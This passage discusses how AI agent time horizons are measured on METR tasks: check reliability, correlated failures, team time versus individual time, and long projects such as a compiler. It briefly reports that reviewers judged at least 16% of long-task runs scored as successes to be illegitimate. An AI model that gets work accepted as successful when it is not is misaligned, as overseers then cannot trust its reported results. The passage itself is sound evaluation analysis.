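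Real checks may be worse. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. If 16% of accepted parts were faulty, only 3% of projects would have all 20 parts sound.

Retries are also not independent, because agents fail some tasks no matter how many times they try. If an agent always fails 5% of parts, 64% of projects will contain at least one such part. Splitting would still save a lot of labor, since a person could do the one or two parts the agent can't and leave the rest to the agent.

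How easily projects split also affects what a long horizon means. METR's self-contained tasks leave out much of what makes real projects long, because most work that takes people months requires collaboration. In its January note, METR asks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project if it got the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job without feedback. METR could not answer this from its data because none of its tasks involved repeated interaction with a person.

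Tom Cunningham of METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, rather than the time one person would need. According to Cotra, the two have been similar for METR's tasks of up to about 20 hours, but could soon diverge. If a team could finish a project in 100 hours that would take one person 1,000, an agent whose horizon grew from 20 to 100 hours of team time would go from 20 to 1,000 hours of one person's time. Its horizon would double 2.3 times by the first measure and 5.6 times by the second, so steady exponential growth in team time would look faster than exponential on METR's usual chart.

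Agents have already done some very long projects with precise specifications. Cotra cites agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler. The results were imperfect, but these projects would take one person weeks or months. A compiler is unusually easy to check, because developers can run it on thousands of existing programs.

Research projects offer fewer such checks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.
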